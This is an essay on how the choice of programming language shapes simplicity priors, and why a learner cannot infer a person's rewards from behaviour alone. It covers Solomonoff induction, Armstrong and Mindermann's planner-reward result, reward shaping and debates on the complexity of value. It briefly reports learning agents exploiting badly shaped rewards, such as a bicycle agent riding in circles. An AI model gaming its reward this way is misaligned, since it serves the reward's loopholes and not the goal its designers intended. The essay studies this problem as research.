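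Changing the programming language can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c bits and shorten its rival by up to c bits, where c is the length of the interpreter between the languages. The odds between the two can therefore shift by up to 2c bits, so a shift of 100 bits is possible with an interpreter of only 50 bits, about six characters of text. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the matching limit for a single hypothesis, whose prior weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c, and warns that such factors may be large because they grow exponentially with the interpreter's length. For an interpreter of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the theorem allows the odds to shift by up to 16,000 bits. Offsetting the maximum shift would take 16,000 observations, each favoring the other hypothesis by 2 to 1. This is only an upper limit, and the actual shift may be smaller.

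Real choices are noisier than this but can also be more informative. When the assistant handles money, r₁ gives the helpful act an 88% chance of being preferred and r₂ gives it 12%, so each choice favours one of the two rewards by a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. If r₁ is the true reward, most choices favour r₁ and a few favour r₂, and each comparison adds an average of about 2.2 bits of evidence for r₁. Even a very bad prior therefore does little harm if someone can ask about cases where the two rewards disagree this much. Roughly 27 comparisons about money would cancel a prior of a quintillion to one against r₁.

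### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior generalise from cases like this. They argue that the choice of machine matters at first, but that different priors come to make the same predictions as data accumulate. The invariance theorem implies that any two Solomonoff priors stay within a constant factor of each other on every string, so neither can rule out anything that the other allows. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees that their predictions converge with probability 1.

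Convergence "with probability 1" allows exceptions. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another machine, and a sequence, on which the two machines' predictions never converge. The guarantee also puts no useful limit on how long convergence takes. Neth grants that convergence in the long run has some value, but points out that it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after any finite number of green ones.

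Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, either, because no algorithm can tell in general which of the shorter programs will eventually print the string in question. Defenders answer that we can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

Neth's dilemma is that the answer about approximation undermines the answer about convergence. The argument goes like this:

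1. Any prior that a person or an AI system can actually use is computable.
2. For every computable prior there is a computable sequence to which it assigns probability zero. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to construct one. At each step, compute the prior's forecast for the next bit and write down whichever bit it considers less likely. On this sequence the prior never does better than guessing.
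3. A different computable prior may give that same sequence a positive probability.
4. The two priors then disagree about what is possible, so the theorem about convergence doesn't apply to them.

If a prior treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, for example, Putnam's construction (with ties going to zero) produces a string of zeros. After a million zeros, this prior still gives the next zero a probability of one half, whereas a prior that had put even 1% on "all zeros" would be practically certain of it. The coin-tossing prior counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's because, as Sterkenburg observes, any computable method of prediction does, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the search. Neth also cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's result that when two priors disagree about what is possible, at least one must give some probability to shared evidence driving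 them towards maximal disagreement.

One could object that the uncomputable prior expresses one's real opinion and that the approximation is only a tool for calculating. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense. One could also accept only approximations that agree on what is possible. Neth answers that such approximations would have to rule out some computable patterns from the start, and the Solomonoff prior was attractive because it ruled out none.

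That last drawback is serious for a universal theory of induction, but much less so for a reward model. Anyone who fits weights to a fixed list of features has already ruled out nearly every possible reward function. Within that list, convergence is easy to get. For example, two Laplace priors, one for length in tens of words and one for length in hundreds, both give positive density to every set of weights, so they will eventually agree wherever the data determine the weights. Neth concludes that people can count on convergence only if they share substantive assumptions about the world. Here the shared assumption is the list of features, which is itself a choice of representation.

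### Dominance instead of simplicity

Another theorem supports the Solomonoff prior. If a computable random process generates the data, the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities, again with probability 1. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this result, despite appearances, does not prove that preferring simple hypotheses leads to the truth.

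The reason is visible in the mathematics. Suppose a predictor averages over a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, … and gives each a positive weight w(i):

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i)·μᵢ(x)

All the terms are non-negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i)·μᵢ(x) for every hypothesis on the list, a property called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to what happened, exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. This bound does not grow with the amount of data, so the predictor must eventually do about as well as the best hypothesis on the list.

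The guarantee does not depend on simplicity. We could shuffle the weights so that a very complex program got the largest, and the guarantee would still hold with different constants. The weights do have to shrink eventually, because infinitely many positive numbers with a finite sum must, but that is true whatever order we put the hypotheses in. The theorem does require the true process to be on the list. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg sums up the supposed justification of Occam's razor with "we got out what we put in", since we assume that the world is computable in a certain sense and derive success in worlds that are.

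The constants do matter. With weights of 2^(−K_U), the extra loss is at most about 40 bits if the true hypothesis is 40 bits long, but may be a million bits if it is a million bits long, so the learner does better early on if the truth is short. For values, this may be what matters most, because people will only make a limited number of comparisons. But it helps only if the truth is short in the language the learner uses. Someone who already believes that human values are short in Python has a reason to use a prior based on Python, but the theorem doesn't support that belief.

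### The search for a natural machine

U_bad is obviously contrived, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ little from one another. If someone could define what makes a machine reasonable, that would solve most of the problem.

Müller made a serious attempt. The idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. U_bad can imitate U_nice at a cost of one bit, whereas U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because the interpreter has to contain s. So imagine a random walk among universal machines. Start at any machine, feed it random bits, and after each bit move to the machine that it now imitates (the walk skips any that aren't universal). The walk should reach U_nice easily and U_bad hardly ever. If it settled down, so that in the long run it spent a definite share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging over machines with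 these weights would give a complexity that no longer depended on anyone's choice. (A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an essay that asks whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective, sketched a similar idea about programming languages.)

But Müller proved that the walk has no long-run shares. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of moving further along the chain is therefore 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that enters at M₁ has at least about a 29% chance of never coming back, which rules out long-run shares.

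Smaller collections of machines can have stable shares, and Müller describes an infinite one that does, but we still have to choose which collection to use. Given any collection that works, we can pick a computable rule that swaps output strings around and change every machine to print the swapped string instead of the original. The new collection has the same pattern of imitation and the same shares, but different strings count as simple. Müller interprets the swap as renaming the things the strings stand for. To describe the state of a gas, for example, we could list the positions of the particles before their velocities or the other way round, and nothing about the machines favours either order. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant will run into this ambiguity and fail.

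This is the same problem as Goodman's exchange of "green" and "grue", because swapping the strings that encode r₁ and r₂ leaves every relation between the machines unchanged. The theorems cover only Müller's own construction, and the extension to all other attempts is an informal argument. That argument seems right for any method that considers only how machines relate to one another. It does not rule out choosing a language on other grounds, such as evidence about which distinctions a person's mind makes, or an argument for treating some physical system, perhaps a neural network, as the language.

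Other proposals mostly move the choice somewhere else. One could put a prior over machines and average, but *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this yields the same class of priors as picking single machines, so someone still has to choose the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everybody agree on a "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that people settle on because they expect others to, and account separately for any interpreter they add. Someone who wanted "helpedient" as a basic term would then have to include its definition in the description length, but the agreement wouldn't show that the machine was suited to human values.

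Solomonoff looked for an objective way to choose the machine for a long time but, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Universal Prediction*, eventually accepted the choice as a subjective part of the prior information. This position seems sensible for values. A researcher can pick a language in which the things people probably care about have short names. The prior then expresses the researcher's opinion about people, which others can dispute.

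### When data can overrule the language

By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. So data can outweigh a prior only if the learner can make observations that are more probable under one hypothesis than the other.

Comparisons about money meet this condition for r₁ and r₂, but comparisons about advice don't. After a million comparisons about advice, the learner with language A still favors r₁ by about a trillion to one, and the learner with language B still favors r₂ by about a quintillion to one. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which guarantees agreement only about future observations of the kind the learners are getting. The two learners predict the same choices when the subject is advice, and they can still disagree about the reward function because more than one reward function can lead to the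 same observations.

In this case somebody could collect the missing comparisons, but that isn't always possible. A model of a person contains both a reward function and a planner, which is the function that turns the reward function into actions. Two very different reward functions, each with a matching planner, can predict the same action in every situation the person could ever face. Observing the person's actions then never changes the initial odds between the two models, which depend on the choice of programming language.

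## Inferring a person's reward function from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner that knew what a person would do in every possible situation still could not work out what the person wants, even with a simplicity prior, which favours simple explanations. The learner would also need assumptions that it could not get from observing behaviour.

The learner in their set-up knows the environment and the person's policy π, which gives the action the person takes in each state. It has nothing left to predict. What remains is to explain the policy as the joint work of a reward function R and a planner p:

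p(R) = π

The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) equals the person's policy.

Compatibility with a person's policy π is not enough to rule out any reward function, because any R can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". It also leaves an agent that wants to help with no safe course, since whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

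### Five explanations of a coffee habit

Take a person who drinks coffee when tired and water when rested. A sensible explanation is that the person wants to drink water and manages it except when tired. Armstrong and Mindermann's recipe gives three others, which they call degenerate:

- The person wants nothing. An indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere.
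- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do. The reward R_π is 1 for an action that matches the policy and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing what they in fact do, and always picks the worst action. This is the greedy explanation with both the planner and the reward negated.

Any pair of planner and reward function can be negated without changing the behaviour it produces. The planner −p treats every reward function as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The sensible explanation thus has a negated version, in which the person always wants coffee and manages to get it only when tired.

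| Explanation | Rewards when tired | Rewards when rested | Action the planner takes | What an assistant maximising the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | coffee 0, water 1 | coffee 0, water 1 | lowest reward when tired, highest when rested | always water |
| Sensible, negated | coffee 0, water −1 | coffee 0, water −1 | highest when tired, lowest when rested | always coffee |
| Indifferent | coffee 0, water 0 | coffee 0, water 0 | coffee when tired, water when rested, whatever the rewards | anything |
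| Greedy | coffee 1, water 0 | coffee 0, water 1 | highest | coffee when tired, water when rested |
| Greedy, negated | coffee −1, water 0 | coffee 0, water −1 | lowest | water when tired, coffee when rested |

In every row, the planner picks coffee when tired and water when rested, which is all that anyone could observe. But an assistant that took charge of the drinks would act differently from row to row.

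### Which languages count as reasonable

Let K_L(p, R) be the length of the shortest program for a pair in the programming language L. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false if L is contrived to encode the sensible pair as "0" and give every other pair an extremely long program, so they need a condition on L. Their idea is that a reasonable language should have short programs for six basic operations:

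- f₁ adds the zero reward to a planner, giving (p, 0).
- f₂ adds the greedy planner to a reward function.
- f₃ applies the planner of a pair to its reward, giving the policy p(R).
- f₄ negates both halves of a pair.
- f₅ turns a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it.
- f₆ turns a policy into the reward R_π for following it.

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one. For example, f₃ recovers π from the pair, f₅ makes an indifferent planner out of π, and f₁ adds the zero reward. Write F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the chains that end in the indifferent, greedy and negated greedy pairs, and F₄ for plain negation. A language is c-reasonable if none of these ever lengthens a pair by more than c bits:

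K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c, for every pair (p, R) and i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with the behaviour (Proposition 7). This holds because applying F₁, F₂ or F₃ to the shortest compatible pair gives a degenerate pair at most c bits longer.

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits (Proposition 8), because negating either one gives the other and adds at most c bits.

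Both propositions follow almost immediately from the definition. The substantial claim is that ordinary languages satisfy the definition with a small c. This is plausible, since finding the best action takes a loop and a comparison, and negation takes a minus sign. But even if c is only 20 bits, Proposition 8 allows the prior to favour the sensible pair over its twin by about a million to one. It also allows the reverse, which might happen in a language whose built-in search finds the smallest value instead of the largest. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version expected the central claim to hold but asked for upper bounds on a similar constant.

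A prior that also penalises running time has much the same problem. The indifferent planner ignores its reward, so running it takes about as long as running π. The greedy planner would normally have to run π once for every available action, but if it can read the reward function's source code, it can detect R_π and run π only once. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. A combined explanation can still meet this requirement by using a simple rule to split the states into two groups, then applying the indifferent explanation to one group and the greedy explanation to the other.

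### Whether the sensible explanation is longer

Nothing so far shows that the sensible pair is any longer than the degenerate ones. That is Conjecture 9, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. (They doubt that anyone could define "sensible" formally without already having solved most of the problem.)

They argue mainly that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify the exact size of every such bias in every situation, while the indifferent and greedy explanations contain no bias at all. They also note that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people disagree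 about the rational choice in Allais's puzzle about gambles, sometimes with their own earlier answers. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that none of this compares the complexity of the degenerate pairs with that of the sensible pair. A brain produces the policy, so the policy may be enormously complicated, and the shortest program for it might run the sensible planner on the sensible reward. If so, each degenerate pair, which contains the policy, would consist of the sensible pair plus some extra code and would be slightly longer. A search through programs in order of length would then find the sensible pair first.

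Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much, because a similar argument applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. One could instead treat the whole history as the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, or start from a void and have the laws list everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

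Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict, and that dividing a policy into wants and mistakes is a further step, which would remain even after perfect prediction. Armstrong also compared the two kinds of pair to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a second, complicated picture must be larger than one that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the second is easy to derive from the first. The second picture stands for the full record of the person's biases. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because on the rival hypothesis the shortest program for the behaviour already yields the biases, with no added length.

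Kokotajlo seems to be right that the sensible pair could be huge and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour that is just as complicated. But this requires the brain to work roughly by feeding one reward function into one planner, which is hard to believe. Kokotajlo doubts it too, and expects the simplest account of a person's behaviour to have many components, with room for philosophical dispute about which of them an AI system should serve and which it should improve on. If so, a program for the sensible pair needs extra bits, which the degenerate pairs don't need, to record how that dispute was settled. This is a better reason to accept Conjecture 9 than the ones in the original paper. Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, the sensible pair would be at most c bits simpler than each degenerate pair, by Proposition 7.

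### Why more behaviour cannot settle it

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the odds between the two theories. This is harmless in physics, because anyone who used the angel theory would build the same satellites. Observation also cannot change the odds between explanations that predict the same behaviour from a person. But an AI system that maximised the person's supposed reward would act differently depending on which explanation it used. A comment on the essay gives two examples. Someone might drink coffee only because of a weakness, and be better off with help to stop. By the same reasoning, someone might avoid heroin only because of a mistake, since after trying it they would behave like a person who wanted it.

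People can't settle the matter by talking about themselves, because what they say is also part of the policy. A learner needs some assumption about a person's honesty and self-knowledge before it can treat a remark such as "I'd be exercising now if I were more sensible" as evidence about the planner.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result for one simple bias. A simulated person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and learns from the results. The person registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

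ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 1 and v = 0.5, a person believes that an option that works 40% of the time works 70% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices cannot distinguish this person from an unbiased one whose option does work 70% of the time, and seeing more choices never changes the odds between the two explanations. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 consecutive choices did no better than chance.

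An observer who also sees the real outcomes can tell the two people apart. Interfering with the outcomes sometimes works too. If the person has a confirmation bias, and so tends to dismiss bad news about an option they already believe in, the observer can make that option fail repeatedly and see whether the person gives it up. In the simulations, this separated biased from unbiased choosers after 16 to 27 rounds, though Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real people. The test also doesn't work for some versions of the simple bias.

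The test for confirmation bias works because Biechy and colleagues compare only two planners, a biased chooser and an unbiased one. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is harder, because the policy in it already includes what the person would do under every possible intervention.

### Normative assumptions and the choice of language

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what other people want and when they are making a mistake.

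Researchers who infer rewards routinely make such assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers on a course with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. If a driver overlooks the ice, a method that assumes drivers notice everything can explain the behaviour by adding a bonus for driving on ice to the inferred reward. To make the comparison manageable, the researchers treated the rest of the reward as known.

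Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, jointly infer what a chooser wants and the errors it makes. Their subjects are language models playing games about shared resources, but the method would also suit people. Leaving aside habit and random lapses, the probability of an action with value q is proportional to e^(βq), where β measures how reliably the chooser takes the better option. Reversing the signs of both β and q leaves every probability unchanged, so observed choices can't distinguish a set of values from its negation paired with a negative β. Abels and colleagues exclude the negated version by requiring β ≥ 0, an assumption that no observed choice could justify.

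They also face milder trade-offs. A player who contributes little to a common fund may care little about others, or may fail to think ahead. Allowing for several kinds of error improved their predictions of new choices, which is evidence for a broader family of planners over a narrower one. Predictive accuracy can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices.

What we can infer about a person's reward function depends heavily on how we assume they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. If we assume only that their average loss shrinks towards zero, we can recover the preferred action in each state and in general nothing more. If we assume that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, as in the formula with β, we can bound the error in the whole reward function.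 But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic model of how people choose will ever be entirely correct, so stronger conclusions require a stronger assumption that is probably false in detail.

Formally, a normative assumption amounts to a choice of language. A prior that gives a pair probability 2^(−k) corresponds to a language in which that pair takes about k bits. The assumption that people rarely want the opposite of what they pursue, for example, corresponds to a language in which planners that seek the worst action need long programs. Such a language can't be c-reasonable for a small c, because negating the sensible pair has to add 20 bits if the learner is to assign that pair a million times the probability of its negated twin. Giving the sensible pair a short built-in name is not enough, because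 a language whose basic operations take few bits can build the degenerate pairs from that name with little added length. The assumption has to make some operations take many bits or, like β ≥ 0, exclude some planners from the language.

This formulation does not determine which programming language to choose, and searching for a natural one is the wrong way to decide. Whether a person wants coffee or drinks it in a lapse is a question about that person, and partly about what it means to want something. Someone who builds an answer into the language should still defend that answer.

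Evidence from inside the person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and call because his confidence suggests he has the cards. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read the procedure in her head and found that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and the parts of a brain are not labelled with what they represent.

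### Sparse and dense rewards for the same walk home

Even a learner that knew the planner exactly would have many reward functions to choose from. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a method called potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. They proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, it is also the only kind of change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

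To see why it is safe, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels, then γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the person starts but not on what they do. Bonuses without this structure can lead to very different behaviour from what was intended. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for heading towards its goal but not penalised for heading away.

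In a simple example, a person walks along a corridor of five squares, and the walk ends at home on square 5. At each step the person goes left or right, but going left from square 1 means hitting a wall and staying there. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The *arrival* reward is 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise. The *progress* reward adds shaping to the arrival reward, with potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 for squares 1 to 5. Each potential is the negative of the number of steps left. The *no-backtracking* reward instead uses potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0, which are the values of standing on each square under the arrival reward.

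| Step | Arrival | Progress | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 → 5 (home) | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 → 1 (wall) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.073 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.154 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 |
| 4 → 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.190 |
| Non-zero entries | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 8.1 | 0.59 |

Under all three rewards, the best policy is to go right from every square. From square 1, walking straight home is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 under the arrival reward and 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 4.729 under the progress reward. The difference is 4, as it is for every other plan from square 1. For example, bumping into the wall forever is worth 0 under the arrival reward and 4 under the progress reward.

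The person's mistakes would not help distinguish the three rewards either. At square 4, going right is better than going left by 0.19 under each reward, so somebody who errs more often when less is at stake would err equally often in all three cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy choices of this kind always leave shaping undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that richer data do not change this, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general environments.

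This person's preferences between ways of walking home don't determine whether their reward is sparse or dense. The arrival reward has one non-zero entry and the progress reward has eight, but both describe the same preferences. Of the three rewards, an L1 penalty on the eight entries would choose the no-backtracking reward, which has four non-zero entries, more than the arrival reward, but the smallest total absolute value.

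In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search all the shaped versions of a reward function for one that is easy to read, such as the one with the smallest L1 norm. When they added several kinds of shaping to the reward for a 10 × 10 grid with a single goal square, the search recovered something close to the original, but reward functions learned from simulated comparisons stayed noisy. They also search for the smoothest version and suggest showing people both. They use sparsity to make the reward function easier to read, so they can choose it without claiming anything about what the person wants.

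Shaped rewards are interchangeable only while the discount factor stays fixed. If γ rises to 0.95 and the tables stay the same, bumping into the wall for ever has a value of 0.4/0.05 = 8 under the progress reward, while walking home from square 1 has a value of about 5.1. An agent maximising that reward would turn round on square 4, one step from home, and go back to the wall. Under either of the other two rewards, it would still go home.

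Behaviour also depends on how far ahead a person plans. Someone who looks only one step ahead would walk home under the progress reward, but under the arrival reward they would have no reason to go right rather than left until they reached square 4. So a long-sighted person who wants to be home can behave identically to a short-sighted person who enjoys getting closer.

As Skalse and colleagues found, comparing complete walks from the same starting point doesn't determine the shaping, but comparing parts of the walk could distinguish the rewards. Under the arrival reward, the person is indifferent between a single step from 1 to 2 and a single step from 2 to 1, while under the progress reward they prefer the step towards home. But this only works if people judge each part without considering what it leads to. Jenner and Gleave note that people already tend to reward partial progress, so someone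 who cares only about getting home could easily give answers that produce a dense reward.

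## Whether values have a short definition in non-evaluative terms

For the person walking home, the arrival reward needed only one non-zero entry because our description of the corridor already labelled one square as home. If we had described the corridor as an arrangement of atoms, we would have had to define "home" first. Words like "kind" and "fair" raise the same problem on a larger scale. "Be kind" is short in English, but a program would have to define kindness, because no programming language has a built-in command for it.

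### The complexity-of-value thesis

In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that has to do the right things without observing humans any further once its designers have finished it. He holds that the system's utility function (its reward function, in the terms used here) would have to contain a large amount of data, and that a system built to want something simple would not act acceptably. An older LessWrong page, also titled *Complexity of value*, states this as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. It adds a separate thesis, the fragility of value, which says that losing even a small part of our values could make the result unacceptable. For example, a future that kept everything except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience forever.

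The claim about length is relative to ordinary programming languages. By the invariance theorem, values that take a billion bits in Python are long in every other everyday language too. But we could add a command to Python, good(x), that returns how good x is. Human values would then take one line, and the theorem would still hold, because the interpreter for the new command contains the billion bits. So the claim is best read as covering only languages that someone could build without already knowing what people value.

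Adding the commands kind(x) and fair(x) would be a smaller cheat. The definitions of those two words would no longer count towards the length, but the program would still have to list everything else people value and specify how to trade kindness off against fairness and when either stops mattering. If value is fragile, a program that left out part of this could be very bad.

The condition about not looking at humans excludes a program that tells the system to find out what people want and do it. That is why Arbital's *Complexity of value* denies only that there is a "simple and non-meta solution". A program that consults people can be short because the people supply the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it still needs assumptions about which parts of people's behaviour express what they want.

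Nobody can prove that values have no short program, but Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Most complex things are not very compressible* that finding one would be extremely surprising. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so they can generate hardly any of the possible long texts. A 100-state Turing machine (a very simple computer) that printed *Romeo and Juliet* would be astonishing. Yudkowsky says that things that look complicated almost always are, unless a simple algorithm generated them.

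A hedonist could claim that exception by saying that all our concerns derive from pleasure and pain. But "pleasure" isn't a built-in command in Python either. If hedonism is true, values have a short definition in a vocabulary that includes "pleasure", but how long a definition of "pleasure" would have to be is still an open question.

### Shapelessness and the outsider

Some philosophers make the stronger-sounding claim that no non-evaluative definition exists at all. They start from supervenience, the widely accepted idea that two acts can't differ in an evaluative respect, such as cruelty, unless they also differ in some non-evaluative one. John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that supervenience doesn't guarantee that cruel acts have anything non-evaluative in common. However many cruel acts we list in non-evaluative terms, there may be no way to say in those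 terms why just these acts belong on the list. Simon Blackburn named this idea "shapelessness".

*Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen 2014) collects the examples that make the shapelessness thesis attractive. Margaret Little points out that someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting a party invitation, while causing pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. Simon Kirchin considers a child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing might be cruel, or it might be kind if the chocolate would rot the child's teeth, but sharing the chocolate might be kinder still if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. Kirchin thinks such variations could go on indefinitely.

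Debbie Roberts turns this into an argument about an outsider, someone who watches a community use an evaluative word but doesn't engage with the concerns behind it:

1. If the things the word applies to matched some non-evaluative classification, the outsider could learn that classification and imitate the insiders' use.
2. It is not plausible that an outsider could do this.
3. A ready explanation is that there is no such classification to find.

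Other explanations are possible. As with grue, infinitely many rules fit any finite list of cases, so the outsider may have projected the wrong one. The right rule may also be too long to find. Väyrynen points out that shapelessness is supposed to hold in principle, so it doesn't follow from the pattern being too complex for people to state. Insiders can also be wrong about what is cruel, and an outsider who imitated their use of the word perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Väyrynen has found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest claim anyone there openly defends is that, for all we know, it is true.

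Väyrynen's main objection is that the outsider's trouble isn't specific to values. Many words seem hard to define in terms that don't presuppose them. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define, and "painful" probably can't be explained to someone without the concept. Biologists have similar difficulty defining words for anatomical structures, because a structure can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes or molecules change.

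This seems right, and it changes why the complexity-of-value thesis should worry us. A Python program that recognised horses or pain from raw physical descriptions would also be very long. A learner that already has such concepts has part of the vocabulary in which people express their values, so the worry should be how much complexity the evaluative words add.

They may add less than the examples suggest, because some of the variation comes from context. What counts as selfish depends on the situation. One situation might set the standard as preferring some happiness for oneself over ten units more for other people, and Väyrynen argues that everything selfish by that standard shares a non-evaluative feature. "A good philosopher" works similarly once a hiring committee has decided how much weight to give clarity, originality and rigour, which is very close to the weighted sum w·φ(x). But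 the definition is short only within one context. A learner that moves between contexts also needs a rule for how each context sets the standard or the weights, and that rule could account for most of the definition's length.

### Whether a learnable pattern must be short

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way that descriptive information changes moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and think it was right, until we learn that many more people died as a result. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, reconstructs their case against shapelessness roughly like this:

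1. By supervenience, acts in descriptively identical worlds are morally identical. So there are necessary truths of the form "if D₁, the act is right", "if D₂, the act is right", and so on, where each D is a description in non-moral terms.
2. The right acts are therefore the ones that satisfy "D₁ or D₂ or D₃ …". Either this list has a pattern or it is random.
3. People are finite, yet they manage to grasp the word "right" and apply it to new cases.
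4. They could not do this if the list were random.
5. So the list has a pattern in descriptive terms.

They argue that appealing to words like "generous" doesn't avoid the conclusion, because generosity also supervenes on descriptive facts and people learn that word from finitely many cases too.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, replies that people can master a word without finding anything that all its instances share. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds, which suggests that they learn what a typical bird is like. John Horty's theory is that people learn default rules, such as "birds fly", along with the conditions that override them. Tsu also mentions the word "jade", which people apply consistently even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure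 and chemistry.

These are good objections to the idea of a shared feature, but a definition doesn't have to name one. A program can measure how far something is from a typical bird, or apply a default and then check for exceptions, and either procedure has a description length. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a short definition of jade. Tsu calls this kind of disjunction trivial, which is fair if we want to know what unifies jade, but it doesn't affect the definition's length. So a word can be shapeless in the philosophers' sense and still have a short definition.

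Jay Garfield objects, and Tsu agrees, that if people with limited minds do grasp a pattern, it must be short and clear enough to learn, yet nobody has stated a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people may grasp a pattern they can't articulate. Tsu thinks the three would then have to explain how anyone learns it.

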